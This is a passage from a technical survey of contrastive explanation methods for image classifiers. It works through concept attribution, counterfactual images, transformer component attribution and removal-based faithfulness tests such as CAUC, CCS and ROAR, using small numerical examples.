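| Altered, feature 3 restored | 6.5 | 10.5 | 4 |

Restoring any single feature leaves the label at C, so a tester who watches only the label would conclude that none of the changes was needed. The margin shows that features 1 and 2 contributed three points each and that the generator's change to feature 3 had no effect. In a deep network the regions interact, so their separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect. The tester should therefore also try restoring several at once. This test cannot find a feature that the generator never altered.

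DiDAE, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to make one change at a time. It shifts a single component of an image's internal description, decodes the result into a new image, and counts a flip only if the real classifier changes its label and re-encoding the new image shows that the component moved as intended. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, 40 such flips came from a component automatically named "tracks". The before-and-after pictures showed that the component represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the image. Checking that the intended component moved doesn't rule out other changes.

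Another test keeps the generator and changes the classifier. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) compares two classifiers of smiling, one trained on data in which the men smiled and the women did not. Altering the smile also changed the apparent gender for this biased classifier but not for the other. If the generator always changed gender along with smiles, it would have done so for both classifiers, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

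### Enough to flip the decision, or the cause of it

Even a change that passes all these tests shows only that the altered image gets another label, not what in the original image produced the first one.

The difference is clearest when the change adds something. In the three-feature example, raising feature 2 from 2 to anything above 3 changes the decision to C. But feature 2 is not evidence against A in general, because it also puts A ahead of B. Similarly, a bright patch that changes the label from "healthy" to "tumour" shows what the classifier labels as a tumour, but the patch was not in the original scan, so it cannot have caused the "healthy" label. At most, that label was caused by the absence of the patch and of everything else that would have had the same effect.

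Kelly and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for the original decision. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the label when a mask hides all the others. A complete explanation must also change the label when the mask hides the set itself. If a mask sets features to zero, features 1 and 2 form a complete explanation of A. Together they give A 8 points and every other class 6, but neither feature alone keeps the label A, and hiding both makes B win. The change that flips the label to C involves only feature 2, and it increases that feature instead of hiding it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) has a similar requirement in its formal definition of a cause, which must guarantee the outcome, while the outcome must also fail under some other setting of the variables.

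A change that only removes something comes closer to identifying a cause. If painting over the logo alone changes the label from "heron" to "stork", the label would not have been "heron" without the logo. This test can still miss a cause when the evidence is redundant. If the beak and the logo are each enough for "heron", removing only one leaves the label unchanged, so a counterfactual has to remove both. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each attribute separate scores for sufficiency and necessity.

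Chowdhury and colleagues show a coat that their network had labelled "shirt". When they altered the image until the label changed to "coat", the checked pattern disappeared. Many shirts in the dataset are checked, so the pattern is a likely cause of the mistake, but the decoder could also have changed other things. Removing only the checks from the original picture would better test whether they caused it.

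## Explaining the margin with concepts and internal features

When the network mistook a coat for a shirt, the altered image suggested that the checked pattern was the reason. A heat map over the front of the coat could not have singled out the pattern, because the same pixels carry the garment's colour, pattern and cut. A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a heat map over an aircraft's fuselage, which leaves open whether the network responded to its shape, its markings or something that often appears beside it. The alternative is to divide the margin among features inside the network and then look at pictures to find out what each feature responds to.

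### Contrastive Concept Importance

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the margin among directions in the network's feature space, which they call concepts. Their method, CCI, works as follows:

1. Run image crops from one class through the network and record the activations at a late layer.
2. Find a small set of directions v₁, v₂, … with no negative entries, so that adding them up with non-negative strengths comes close to every recorded activation. This is non-negative matrix factorisation, and Visser and colleagues use ten directions per class.
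3. For a new image, find the strengths u₁, u₂, … that best rebuild its activation as Σ uᵢvᵢ.
4. Feed the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network to get a rebuilt margin M̂(u), and apply Integrated Gradients to it, with all strengths at zero as the baseline.

The score of concept i is then

CCIᵢ = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M̂(αu)/∂uᵢ dα

A positive score means the concept favours the winning class over the competitor, and a negative score means the opposite. Its size is the number of points of margin the concept accounts for. CRAFT, the earlier method that supplied the first three steps, measures importance by how much the output varies with each concept, so its scores cannot be negative. A user learns what a concept stands for by looking at the crops in which it is strongest.

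In the experiments, the concepts come from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. Only averaging over positions and a linear output layer follow, so the gradient is the same all along the path and the integral is unnecessary:

CCIᵢ = uᵢ × (w(a) − w(b))·vᵢ

Suppose the inputs to the three-feature classifier are last-layer features, and the concepts are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With strengths of 2 and 1, the concepts add up to exactly the input (2, 2, 1).

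| Concept | Strength | Adds to A's logit | Adds to B's logit | CCI for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first concept accounts for all of A's logit, but it also raises B's logit by three quarters as much. Visser and colleagues recommend showing both logit effects next to the CCI score, because a score near zero can mean either that a concept affects neither logit or that it raises both equally.

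Averaging the scores over many images, such as all those the network labels "beagle" or only those it confuses, gives a profile of the boundary between two classes. Visser and colleagues define one average that keeps the signs and one that ignores them. Under the formula above, the second adds no information, because strengths are never negative, so a concept's sign depends only on the two classes' weights and is the same in every image. The second average would add information only for concepts from an earlier layer, which could favour the beagle in some images and the foxhound in others.

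The user also has to choose which class's images supply the concepts. Visser and colleagues use the winning class, which gives detailed concepts for that class but may miss a feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack, even though its absence could be part of the reason for the label "beagle". Concepts from the competing class's images may miss features that only the winning class has. A basis shared by all classes would avoid both gaps and make different pairs of classes comparable, but Visser and colleagues leave it to future work.

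### Beagles, foxhounds and ridgebacks

The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. Of the ten beagle concepts, concept 2 had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound even though it comes from beagle pictures. Concept 9 was important for the beagle logit but much less so for the margin. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts that mostly cancelled in the margin. When the competitor was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network seldom confuses with a beagle, the same concepts favoured the beagle more clearly, and some slightly lowered the ridgeback's logit.

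This suggests that the network confuses beagles with foxhounds because it has plenty of evidence for a hound but little that separates the two breeds. The scores do not show whether the network failed to learn a distinguishing feature or the ten concepts left one out.

To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 class pairs by subtracting the part of the original activation that lies along the concepts' directions. The margin moved further in the predicted direction than when they removed random concepts. CCI's advantage over ordinary importance scores was clearest for concepts that favour the competitor, which an ordinary ranking is not designed to find.

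The agreement in direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing a single concept this way changes the margin by −(a·v)(w(a) − w(b))·v, where a is the activation and v is the concept's direction scaled to length 1. Neither a nor v has negative entries, so a·v cannot be negative and the margin has to move the way the CCI score predicts. When two concepts are removed at once, this is likely but not certain. The ranking also identified concepts with larger effects, which is more informative.

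Another experiment compared each concept's effect on the chosen pair with its effect on a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. For the beagle and the foxhound, removing the top two concepts also changed the contrast between dogs and everything else. Across 12 winning classes, the effect on the pair grew relative to the effect on the group as the competitor became more distant. Some of this growth would probably occur with any concepts, because the weights of unrelated classes differ more, so almost any change moves their margin further. Repeating the test with random concepts would show how much of the growth is due to CCI.

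### What the rebuilt activation loses

CCI explains the margin of the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the margin of the image. If e is the rebuilding error, the margin is off by (w(a) − w(b))·e, so the effect depends on the error's direction as well as its length. If the three-feature input (2, 2, 1) is rebuilt as (3, 2, 1), the error has length 1 and A still leads B by 1. If it is rebuilt as (2, 1.4, 1.6), the error has length 0.85 and B wins. An error cannot reverse the order of the two classes if it is shorter than the input's distance to their boundary in feature space, which is 0.71 in this example.

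In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations entering its output layer with CRAFT's reconstructions. Only 40 per cent of the train images kept the right label. A smaller reconstruction error did not always mean a more faithful result. On ImageNet, another method, ICE, had the smallest mean squared error (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT), but its predictions diverged more from the original ones (a KL divergence of 0.359, against 0.240 for CRAFT).

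Their method adds this divergence to the quantity that the factorisation minimises. This lowered the divergence to 0.220 and sometimes changed the explanation. For rabbits, the top concept was the head with CRAFT and body fur with the new method. To explain the margin, it would be better to penalise the error in the margin itself. If a competitor's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the margin shrinks by 4.6, but the divergence grows by only about 0.0001.

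Bhusal and colleagues found that their faithfulness scores improved sharply as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 25, then levelled off. The ten concepts in CCI may therefore be too few, although the two studies used different networks.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, used a stricter test. They multiplied each concept's strength by its published importance, added up the products, and compared the result with the network's output for every class. None of the seven methods closely matched the output. On an error scale from 0 to 1, a sparse autoencoder (a small network that re-expresses activations with a few active features at a time) scored 0.195 and CRAFT 0.878, although CRAFT's sums were still highest for the network's predicted class 90.6 per cent of the time. They attribute the errors partly to concepts learned from one class's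 images, which rebuild other classes' images badly. CCI could have the same problem when it has to use beagle concepts to rebuild an image of a foxhound that the network mistook for a beagle.

The test is somewhat unfair to CRAFT, whose importance scores were not meant to be added up. CCI scores add up to the rebuilt margin, except for the difference between the two classes' constant terms. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the absolute size of the scores and trust their order and signs more. Reporting the rebuilt margin next to the real one would show readers how much caution is needed for each image.

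### Switching features off

Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on a ConvNeXt network that recognises 70 families of aircraft, and picked eight of the autoencoder's 8,192 features to test. These eight responded mainly to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts of biplanes, though none responded to only one part. Blurring the region where a feature was strongest, together with its surroundings, lowered the margin by an average of 4.909 and changed 22 per cent of the labels. Blurring a random region of the same size lowered it by 1.106. But switching the feature off everywhere in the image lowered the margin by only 0.113 and changed no labels.

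Blurring a region disturbs every feature in it, so its effect is not directly comparable to that of switching off a single feature. Still, a feature can be active in a region that matters to the decision and contribute almost nothing to the decision itself. In the most extreme case, a feature for the fairings under the wings, blurring the feature's region changed 54 per cent of the labels, but switching the feature off had no measurable effect on the margin. An explanation that named this feature from the images that activate it and then cited the blurring result would be plausible but wrong.

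The logit and the margin sometimes fell by different amounts. Switching off a feature for airliner windows lowered the correct class's logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, presumably because most airliners have these windows. Switching off a feature found around the wings and engines of the Boeing 747 lowered the margin more than the logit, by 0.352 against 0.237.

If the evidence is spread over many features, it makes sense to switch off several together. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the label. Their concepts already have names because they come from words that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, places in the same space as images. A linear map converts the classifier's features into that space and back. They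 pool the sets over all images with the same mistake, such as lakes labelled "pasture", and in most cases ten or fewer sets covered every image.

These explanations are less strictly contrastive than a margin, because a change to any other label counts. In the three-feature example, {feature 1} and {feature 2} both qualify, although the two removals produce different new labels. The search also assumes that restoring a concept never moves the label away from the original one. Canizales and colleagues give experimental support for this assumption, but a concept with a negative CCI score, such as the beagle concept that favours the foxhound, could violate it.

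One of the three ways Canizales and colleagues remove concepts first rewrites the features as a short list of concepts. For VGG networks, this step alone often changed the label before any concept had been removed, so they dropped the method. The concepts "fairy" and "coal" were among the common explanations for satellite pictures correctly labelled "annual crop". These could be real quirks of the classifier or errors in translating its features into concepts. Canizales and colleagues suspect that poor linear maps, rather than the network's own reasoning, may explain why VGG's concepts were the least plausible.

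### Components of a vision transformer

A transformer allows a division of the margin that needs no learned concepts. Its layers combine attention, split into units called heads, with small networks called MLPs that process each patch separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, and the output layer reads the logits from that total. If o(c) is what component c adds, then, apart from constant terms,

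z(a) − z(b) = Σ o(c)·(w(a) − w(b))

This is exact if we treat the rescaling before the output layer as fixed. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) used similar projections for single classes and found that MLPs pushed towards particular classes more strongly than attention did, mostly in late layers.

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, applied the method to a logit difference in BEiT, a transformer trained to predict hidden patches by choosing from a fixed list of visual codes. They drew 10,000 dart shapes, which look like triangles with a notch in one side, and hid the notch. The logit difference compared codes that fill the notch with codes that leave it open, so it was not a margin between object classes. BEiT usually filled the notch, but the running total favoured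 neither answer until the last layer. One head in the first layer (L0H9) contributed a little towards filling, and one much later (L9H6) contributed against it.

Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of L0H9 by 0.3, and BEiT's predictions shifted to the open notch. L0H9's direct contribution was far too small to explain this shift, so its influence must have passed mainly through later components. The formula assigns those effects to the later components. Direct attribution therefore divides the margin correctly but can badly underestimate the influence of an early component. The evidence comes from one network and artificial shapes, and Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads and many multipliers before choosing this case.

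*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) divides a similar margin, between the words "bird" and "rabbit", among the layers and heads of a multimodal language model. The paper also reads out what individual image patches encode. Since this readout does not establish a cause, the paper deletes the patches' internal representations as a check.

Only one of the recent examples uses a margin between two ordinary ImageNet classes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains a vision transformer's output for a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the logit was 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat". It divides this margin of 0.55 among the 196 image patches, though the method also works for internal components. The method learns a ranking of the patches over 2,000 steps. At each step it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k top-ranked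 patches, replaces the rest with their average colour, and adjusts the ranking to increase the margin. The dog's face and paws ranked highest and the cat's face and ears lowest. Keeping the top 2 per cent, about four patches, was enough to make "basenji" the winner.

The method also scored highest on a test of how well the kept patches preserve the margin. But it had trained on this image for nearly the same goal, and Arora and colleagues say the result confirms only that their algorithm runs on vision transformers. Because the two animals are in separate places, almost any contrastive method should separate the dog from the cat. A single image also cannot show whether the network usually recognises basenjis by their faces.

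### Predicted and actual changes in the margin

Gradient explanations of the margin assume that its slope at the image predicts what a change will do. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, tested this directly. They studied attention modules, small units in a convolutional network that multiply its features by weights to strengthen some and weaken others. If F holds the features before the module and δ is the change that the module makes, then

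predicted change = ∇M(F)·δ

actual change = M(F + δ) − M(F)

M is the margin of the correct class over its strongest competitor with the module switched off, and the competitor stays the same throughout. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between ∇M and the change δ, ∇M·δ / (‖∇M‖ ‖δ‖). It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the size of the change.

For instance, a module that halves features 1 and 3 of the three-feature input changes it by (−1, 0, −0.5). The gradient of A's margin over B is (0, 1, −1), so the predicted change in the margin is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.32. The prediction is exact because the classifier is linear. But C now has the highest logit, 6 against A's 5, and a margin over B cannot show this.

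Puhan and Priya trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, each with a single SimAM or CBAM module in one of the network's four stages. The table compares predicted and actual changes on the test images.

| Module and stage | Correlation | Average error | Same sign | ReLUs that switched | Correlation of alignment with actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAM, 1 | −0.16 | 21.67 | 35% | 36% | −0.14 |
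| SimAM, 2 | 0.28 | 7.45 | 86% | 29% | 0.28 |
| SimAM, 3 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 91% | 6% | 0.89 |
| SimAM, 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 99.9% | 8% | 0.97 |
| CBAM, 1 | −0.04 | 11.16 | 74% | 30% | −0.03 |
| CBAM, 2 | 0.68 | 14.39 | 99% | 31% | 0.17 |
| CBAM, 3 | 0.77 | 5.32 | 85% | 21% | 0.72 |
| CBAM, 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 99.98% | 8% | 0.93 |

The prediction is nearly perfect in the last stage, but there is little room for error there. In ResNet-18, the only nonlinear step between that stage's module and the logits is one ReLU layer. The prediction was also good for the last module of five networks with modules in every block, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Having so little nonlinearity before the logits also supports CCI's use of the penultimate layer.

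In the first stage, the gradient was useless for predicting the change in margin. For SimAM, the predicted direction was wrong for about two thirds of the images, although this network was the most accurate of the ResNet-18 versions with a single module. A correct sign is not enough either. For the CBAM module in stage 2, the sign was right for 99 per cent of the images, but the average error was 14.39 points of margin. Agreement in sign is easy to achieve if a module moves nearly every image's margin the same way.

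These results cover small images and two kinds of module, and switching on a whole module is a large change. But a pixel gradient map is computed through all the layers that made the prediction fail in stage 1, so it may not accurately predict what happens when someone covers the dog's face.

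## Testing explanations by removing parts of the image

Removal tests cover the regions of an image that a map ranks highest, such as a dog's face, and check how the model's output changes. Most of them record the winning class's logit or probability, which suits a map of one class's score. But a contrastive map explains why one class beat another, and the winner's probability can fall for reasons unrelated to that comparison.

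### Recording the margin

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog on a couch "beagle". The dog's body adds 3 to both the beagle and foxhound logits, its ears add 2 to only the beagle logit, and its legs add 1 to only the foxhound logit. The table shows the effect of hiding each region.

| Hidden region | Beagle logit | Foxhound logit | Couch logit | Probability of beagle | Beagle's probability minus foxhound's | Margin over foxhound |
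|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Body | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Ears | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 3 |

Hiding the body lowers the probability of "beagle" almost as much as hiding the ears does, but it leaves the margin over "foxhound" at 2 because the body supported both breeds equally. A test that measures the probability of the predicted class would therefore give a map of the body nearly as high a score as a map of the ears, although only the ears put the beagle ahead of the foxhound. The legs count against the beagle, so hiding them should raise the margin, but tests that hide only the top-ranked pixels don't check this.

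The competitor can also change during the test. If we hide the ears and then the body as well, the logits for beagle, foxhound and couch go from (7, 5, 4) to (5, 5, 4) and then to (2, 2, 4), so the couch overtakes the foxhound. The margin between beagle and foxhound goes from 2 to 0 and stays there. A tester who instead compares the beagle with the strongest other class at each step gets 2, 0 and −2, and may wrongly conclude that the body also favoured the beagle over the foxhound.

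A test of a claim about the foxhound has to keep the foxhound as the competitor throughout. The tester should still report when a third class gets the highest score, because from then on the comparison between the two breeds no longer determines the network's prediction. A claim about the log-odds covers every other class, so it should also predict the rise in the couch's score.

### CAUC and CDROP

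Xie and colleagues proposed two removal scores for contrastive maps. Both start from the product

s(r) = P(a) × (1 − P(b))

where a is the explained class, b is the competitor or group of competitors, and the network sees the image without its r − 1 highest-ranked pixels. If the map is right, P(a) falls and P(b) rises, so s should drop quickly. The contrastive area under the curve is

CAUC = (1/n) × Σ s(r), summed from r = 1 to m

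where n is the number of pixels in the image and m is the number whose value is at least half the map's maximum. Lower is better. The scores on which CWOX beat the other methods were averages of CAUC.

The cut-off at m leaves out the many pixels that a ReLU has set to zero, whose order is meaningless. But sums over different numbers of pixels are not comparable, so Xie and colleagues use the smallest m among the maps they compare. They acknowledge that this ignores some relevant pixels in the other maps. It also makes a map's score depend on which other maps are in the comparison. The CWOX map for "cello" against "violin" scored 0.023 when the test deleted 2,377 pixels. The same map scored 0.0153 in a comparison where a more compact map limited the test to 1,223 pixels (Xie, Li and colleagues, *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification (Supplementary Material)*).

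The second score, the weighted drop in contrastive score, uses all m pixels of each map:

CDROP = (s(1) − s(m + 1)) / log₂(1 + max(m, τ)/τ)

Here τ is 5 per cent of the image's pixels, and a higher CDROP score is better. The denominator is 1 for maps that highlight up to 5 per cent of the image and 2 for maps that highlight 15 per cent. The penalty exists because large highlighted areas distract people, so CDROP mixes readability with faithfulness. In the cello example, the plain Grad-CAM map scored 0.309 and the CWOX map 0.505. If the image had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, undoing the penalty gives drops of about 0.79 and 0.51. Removing the plain map's pixels had the larger effect, but there were five times as many of them.

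Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object to both scores. They argue that the cut-off works for maps with many zeros but gives erratic results on the dense maps that some transformer methods produce. They also argue that multiplying probabilities gives "misleadingly low" CAUC values when the competitor starts with a low probability. They describe this as a penalty, but lower CAUC is better, so misleadingly low values would make a map look better than it is.

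The product has a weakness when the competitor is improbable. If P(b) starts at 0.02, the factor 1 − P(b) starts at 0.98 and hardly changes unless P(b) rises a lot, so the score mostly tracks the winner's probability, as in an ordinary removal test. A third class can also affect the score. Hiding the beagle's body lowers s from 0.75 to 0.44, although the margin over the foxhound does not change.

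### CCS and the order of the classes

Elisha and colleagues replace the product with a difference. Their Contrastive Contrastivity Score is

CCS = AUC over α of [f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)]

where f is the softmax probability and x_α is the image after the share α of its highest-ranked pixels has turned black. The share rises from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. Higher is supposed to be better.

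Whether a higher score is better depends on the order of the classes. Here, A is the class the network predicted. If the map marks evidence for A over B, hiding that evidence should shrink f_A − f_B, so a good map should score low. With the beagle as A, hiding the ears gives 0 and hiding the body gives 0.40, so the body gets the higher score even though it is the wrong region.

The definition avoids this by saying that the map explains why B is preferred to A. Hiding evidence for B, such as the legs, then raises the gap to 0.86, so a high score is good. But such a map shows what counted against the network's decision, whereas Elisha and colleagues present CCS as a test for questions such as "Why sports car and not convertible?" Their appendix also computes contrastive maps from f_A − f_B, the opposite order. The method with the highest CCS in their experiments also did best on an ordinary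 removal test, which suggests that their code used a consistent order. Anyone who implements the score from the formula should check which class the map favours.

Whichever order is used, CCS does not subtract the gap in the unaltered image, so a removal that has no effect still scores the original gap, which is 0.73 in the example. The score also depends on third classes because it is a difference between probabilities, which is why it falls from 0.73 to 0.40 when the body is removed.

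### Results for nine methods

Elisha and colleagues applied CCS to two convolutional networks and two sizes of vision transformer on three datasets: ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. The competitor was the next most probable class in the predicted class's group, as defined by the WordNet hierarchy. They adapted methods without a contrastive version by explaining the difference between the two classes' scores. They count ten methods, five for each type of network, but IIA, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, is on both lists. The table gives CCS on ImageNet, apparently multiplied by 100.

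| Method for convolutional networks | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Method for transformers | ViT-Base | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 25.15 | IIA | 20.12 | 19.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 22.72 | Transformer Attribution | 18.47 | 18.45 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 22.29 | GAE | 18.24 | 18.17 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 16.76 | Attention rollout | 14.66 | 14.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 13.57 | Grad-CAM | 12.49 | 12.68 |

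The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. Grad-CAM came second on convolutional networks and last on transformers. IIA came first everywhere, but three of the four people who proposed CCS also helped to develop IIA, so an independent replication would be useful.

The contrastive scores rank methods differently. On ResNet-50, CCS puts SHAP ahead of Integrated Gradients, while CAUC and CDROP put it behind. CDROP also ranks IIA only third, after Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues count this against CDROP because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. CDROP may well be flawed, but IIA's third place is not evidence of it, because they are judging a faithfulness score by how plausible its top-ranked maps look.

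They also introduced a score for contrasting a class with the rest of its group, and IIA scored only 5.38 on it with ResNet-50. They suggest that a class may be harder to contrast with a whole group than with a single class. Comparing this score with CCS cannot support that suggestion, because the group score averages changes in probability, while CCS averages the gap itself. A removal with no effect therefore gets a group score of zero but may get a high CCS.

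### Judging a map by the quantity it came from

A contrastive map may do well on a removal test only because the test measures the same quantity the map was computed from. Eriksson and colleagues saw this when they tested very small pixel changes, where each kind of gradient map did best on the measure it was computed from.

A map of the decision margin should be tested on whether it predicts changes in the margin, not changes in the winning class's logit, which it was never meant to explain. But the test is informative only if the map could fail it. A gradient guarantees only the effect of very small changes to the image, so removing large regions, such as by blurring half a bird, is a real test of a gradient map. For a method that learns its map by hiding regions, the same test is close to the training objective, and hiding the regions in a different way would be fairer.

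A method can score highly on a removal test without trying to describe how the model behaves, by searching directly for the order of removal that changes the prediction most. Wang and Wang showed this in 2024, according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues.

A margin map may beat a logit map on a margin test only because the two maps explain different outputs. To learn which explanation method is better, the tester has to compute every map for the same margin.

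### Images unlike the training data

Images with hidden pixels differ from the training data, and that difference alone can lower the output. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with this. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, retrains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels supposedly did not matter. By this test, many popular methods did no better than ranking pixels at random.

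Cai and colleagues attribute much of that result to negative scores. In a picture of a kite (the bird), pixels with negative scores often lie on the bird, because they are stronger evidence for some other class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so these pixels stay, and the retrained network recognises the bird from them. When Cai and colleagues instead removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores first, accuracy fell to 6 per cent below that for random removal. This problem should particularly affect contrastive maps, because they are meant to give negative scores to parts of the object that favour the competitor.

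Retraining also changes what the test measures. The classifier that tells herons from storks relies on a photographer's logo. If we remove the logo from every picture and retrain, the new network can learn to use beaks and remain accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the logo would then fail ROAR, because ROAR measures whether a network can learn the task from what remains in the images, not which parts the original network used.

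Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels, hide the rest, and retrain only the output layer so that the model stays closer to the original network. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes makes this about 100 times as fast as full retraining. They also run the reverse test, which removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, and report the gap in accuracy between the two tests. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gap was 2.84 points for the plain gradient, 21.50 for Integrated Gradients, and 30.07 for a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs. On Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, the gap was only 3.31 points for Integrated Gradients but 30.05 for the averaged version.

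Part of the evidence for the new test is that, on smaller datasets, it ranks Integrated Gradients above the plain gradient, as expected from theory. This reasoning is circular, because the test is supposed to determine which method is better. Claims about the margin face another problem, because the test retrains the output-layer weights, and the margin depends directly on the difference between two classes' weights in that layer. The result can therefore show that the kept pixels contain useful information, but not that they produced the original margin.

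For margins, it is better to leave the network unchanged and control for the damage done by hiding part of the image. Hiding a random region of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the patch itself. Recording the margin also helps, because damage that lowers the logits of two similar classes equally does not change the margin between them. The control is still necessary because damage can also favour one class.

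### Fill, share and output

Every removal test involves choices that can change its result. The most obvious is what to fill the removed area with, since painting a black dog black removes very little. Elisha and colleagues tried fills other than black, including blurring and noise, and report that the trends stayed the same. Eriksson and colleagues found similar results with three fills. These findings are reassuring for the methods tested, but they are averages over many images and do not show that the fill is harmless for any particular picture.

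The fill can also favour one type of method. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline, and a test that replaces pixels with the same baseline makes the same comparison. Cai and colleagues think the fill and baseline should match, because attributions have no clear meaning apart from their baseline. Matching them is reasonable for testing whether Integrated Gradients works as intended, but it makes comparisons with methods that have no baseline unfair.

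The share removed matters because some maps are very compact. The CWOX maps based on Grad-CAM averaged about 2,000 strongly highlighted pixels on ResNet-50. The first step of CCS hides 10 per cent of the image, or about 5,000 pixels at the usual size. It would therefore hide all the strongly highlighted pixels at once and could not test whether the map ranked them correctly. Later steps would hide pixels with a map value of zero, in an arbitrary order.

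The sign of an effect can depend on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability if it raises the competing classes' logits by more. Suppose a dog's face adds 1 to the foxhound logit and 3 to the beagle logit. Hiding the face lowers the foxhound's logit but may raise its probability. Elisha and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are bounded and easier to interpret, but the margin avoids this ambiguity when comparing two classes. A tester who has only the probabilities can compute the margin as log P(a) − log P(b).

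### Do rankings carry over between networks?

Grad-CAM's fall from second place to last suggests that a method tested on one kind of network may not suit another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues examined this with 13 attribution methods and eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images throughout. The networks were ResNet-50 and seven transformers of various designs.

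The pointing-game rankings were only weakly similar across networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between two networks. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the EfficientViT networks, which use a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box for 98 per cent of images on ResNet-50 and 55 per cent on that EfficientViT. A random point would fall inside the box for about 61 per cent of images.

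The high scores were misleading because the boxes covered 59 per cent of the average image. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured how much of each map fell inside the object's exact outline, no method they tested this way exceeded 0.60. By this measure, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. On the standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM had the best localisation scores, although it had the lowest CCS in the study by Elisha and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of Grad-CAM and different rival methods, but the contrast is another reason not to treat localisation as evidence of faithfulness.

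The main test of faithfulness was faithfulness correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of each set's attributions with the change in the model's output. The average correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and the methods showed no consistent difference in a statistical test (p = 0.57).

The set-up is probably part of the reason. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and each image had only 20 sets. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by about that much, so a single image's score is almost entirely due to chance.

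The differences between the averages are harder to dismiss. Nishankar and colleagues compare the averages with the spread of single-image scores, but an average over 1,000 independent images should vary by less than 0.01. Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.085 and Integrated Gradients −0.047 on one EfficientViT, a much larger difference. The p-value shows that no method was consistently better across the eight networks, but it does not rule out real differences on one of them.

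The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map before evaluating it, so a pixel that lowers the class score counts as if it raised it. This should lower the correlation for any method with signed maps. It cannot fully explain the low correlations, because Grad-CAM's were also near zero and its maps have no negative values. Because the benchmark evaluates explanations of single classes and discards signs, it cannot rank methods for explaining margins. It does show that a contrastive method tested only on ResNet-50 needs testing again on a transformer.

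### Directed Prediction Change

In most removal tests, the output is expected to fall when a feature with a positive score is replaced. For gradients, this expectation is wrong half the time. In the three-feature example, the gradient of A's margin over B is (0, 1, −1). If feature 2, whose value is 2, is replaced with an average value of 3, the margin rises from 1 to 2, exactly as the gradient predicts. An ordinary removal test would still count this against the gradient, because replacing a feature with a positive score raised the margin.

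Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct this by taking the direction of the replacement into account. If aᵢ is the feature's attribution, xᵢ its value and bᵢ the replacement, the corrected change is

DPC = sign(aᵢ) × sign(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (output after − output before)

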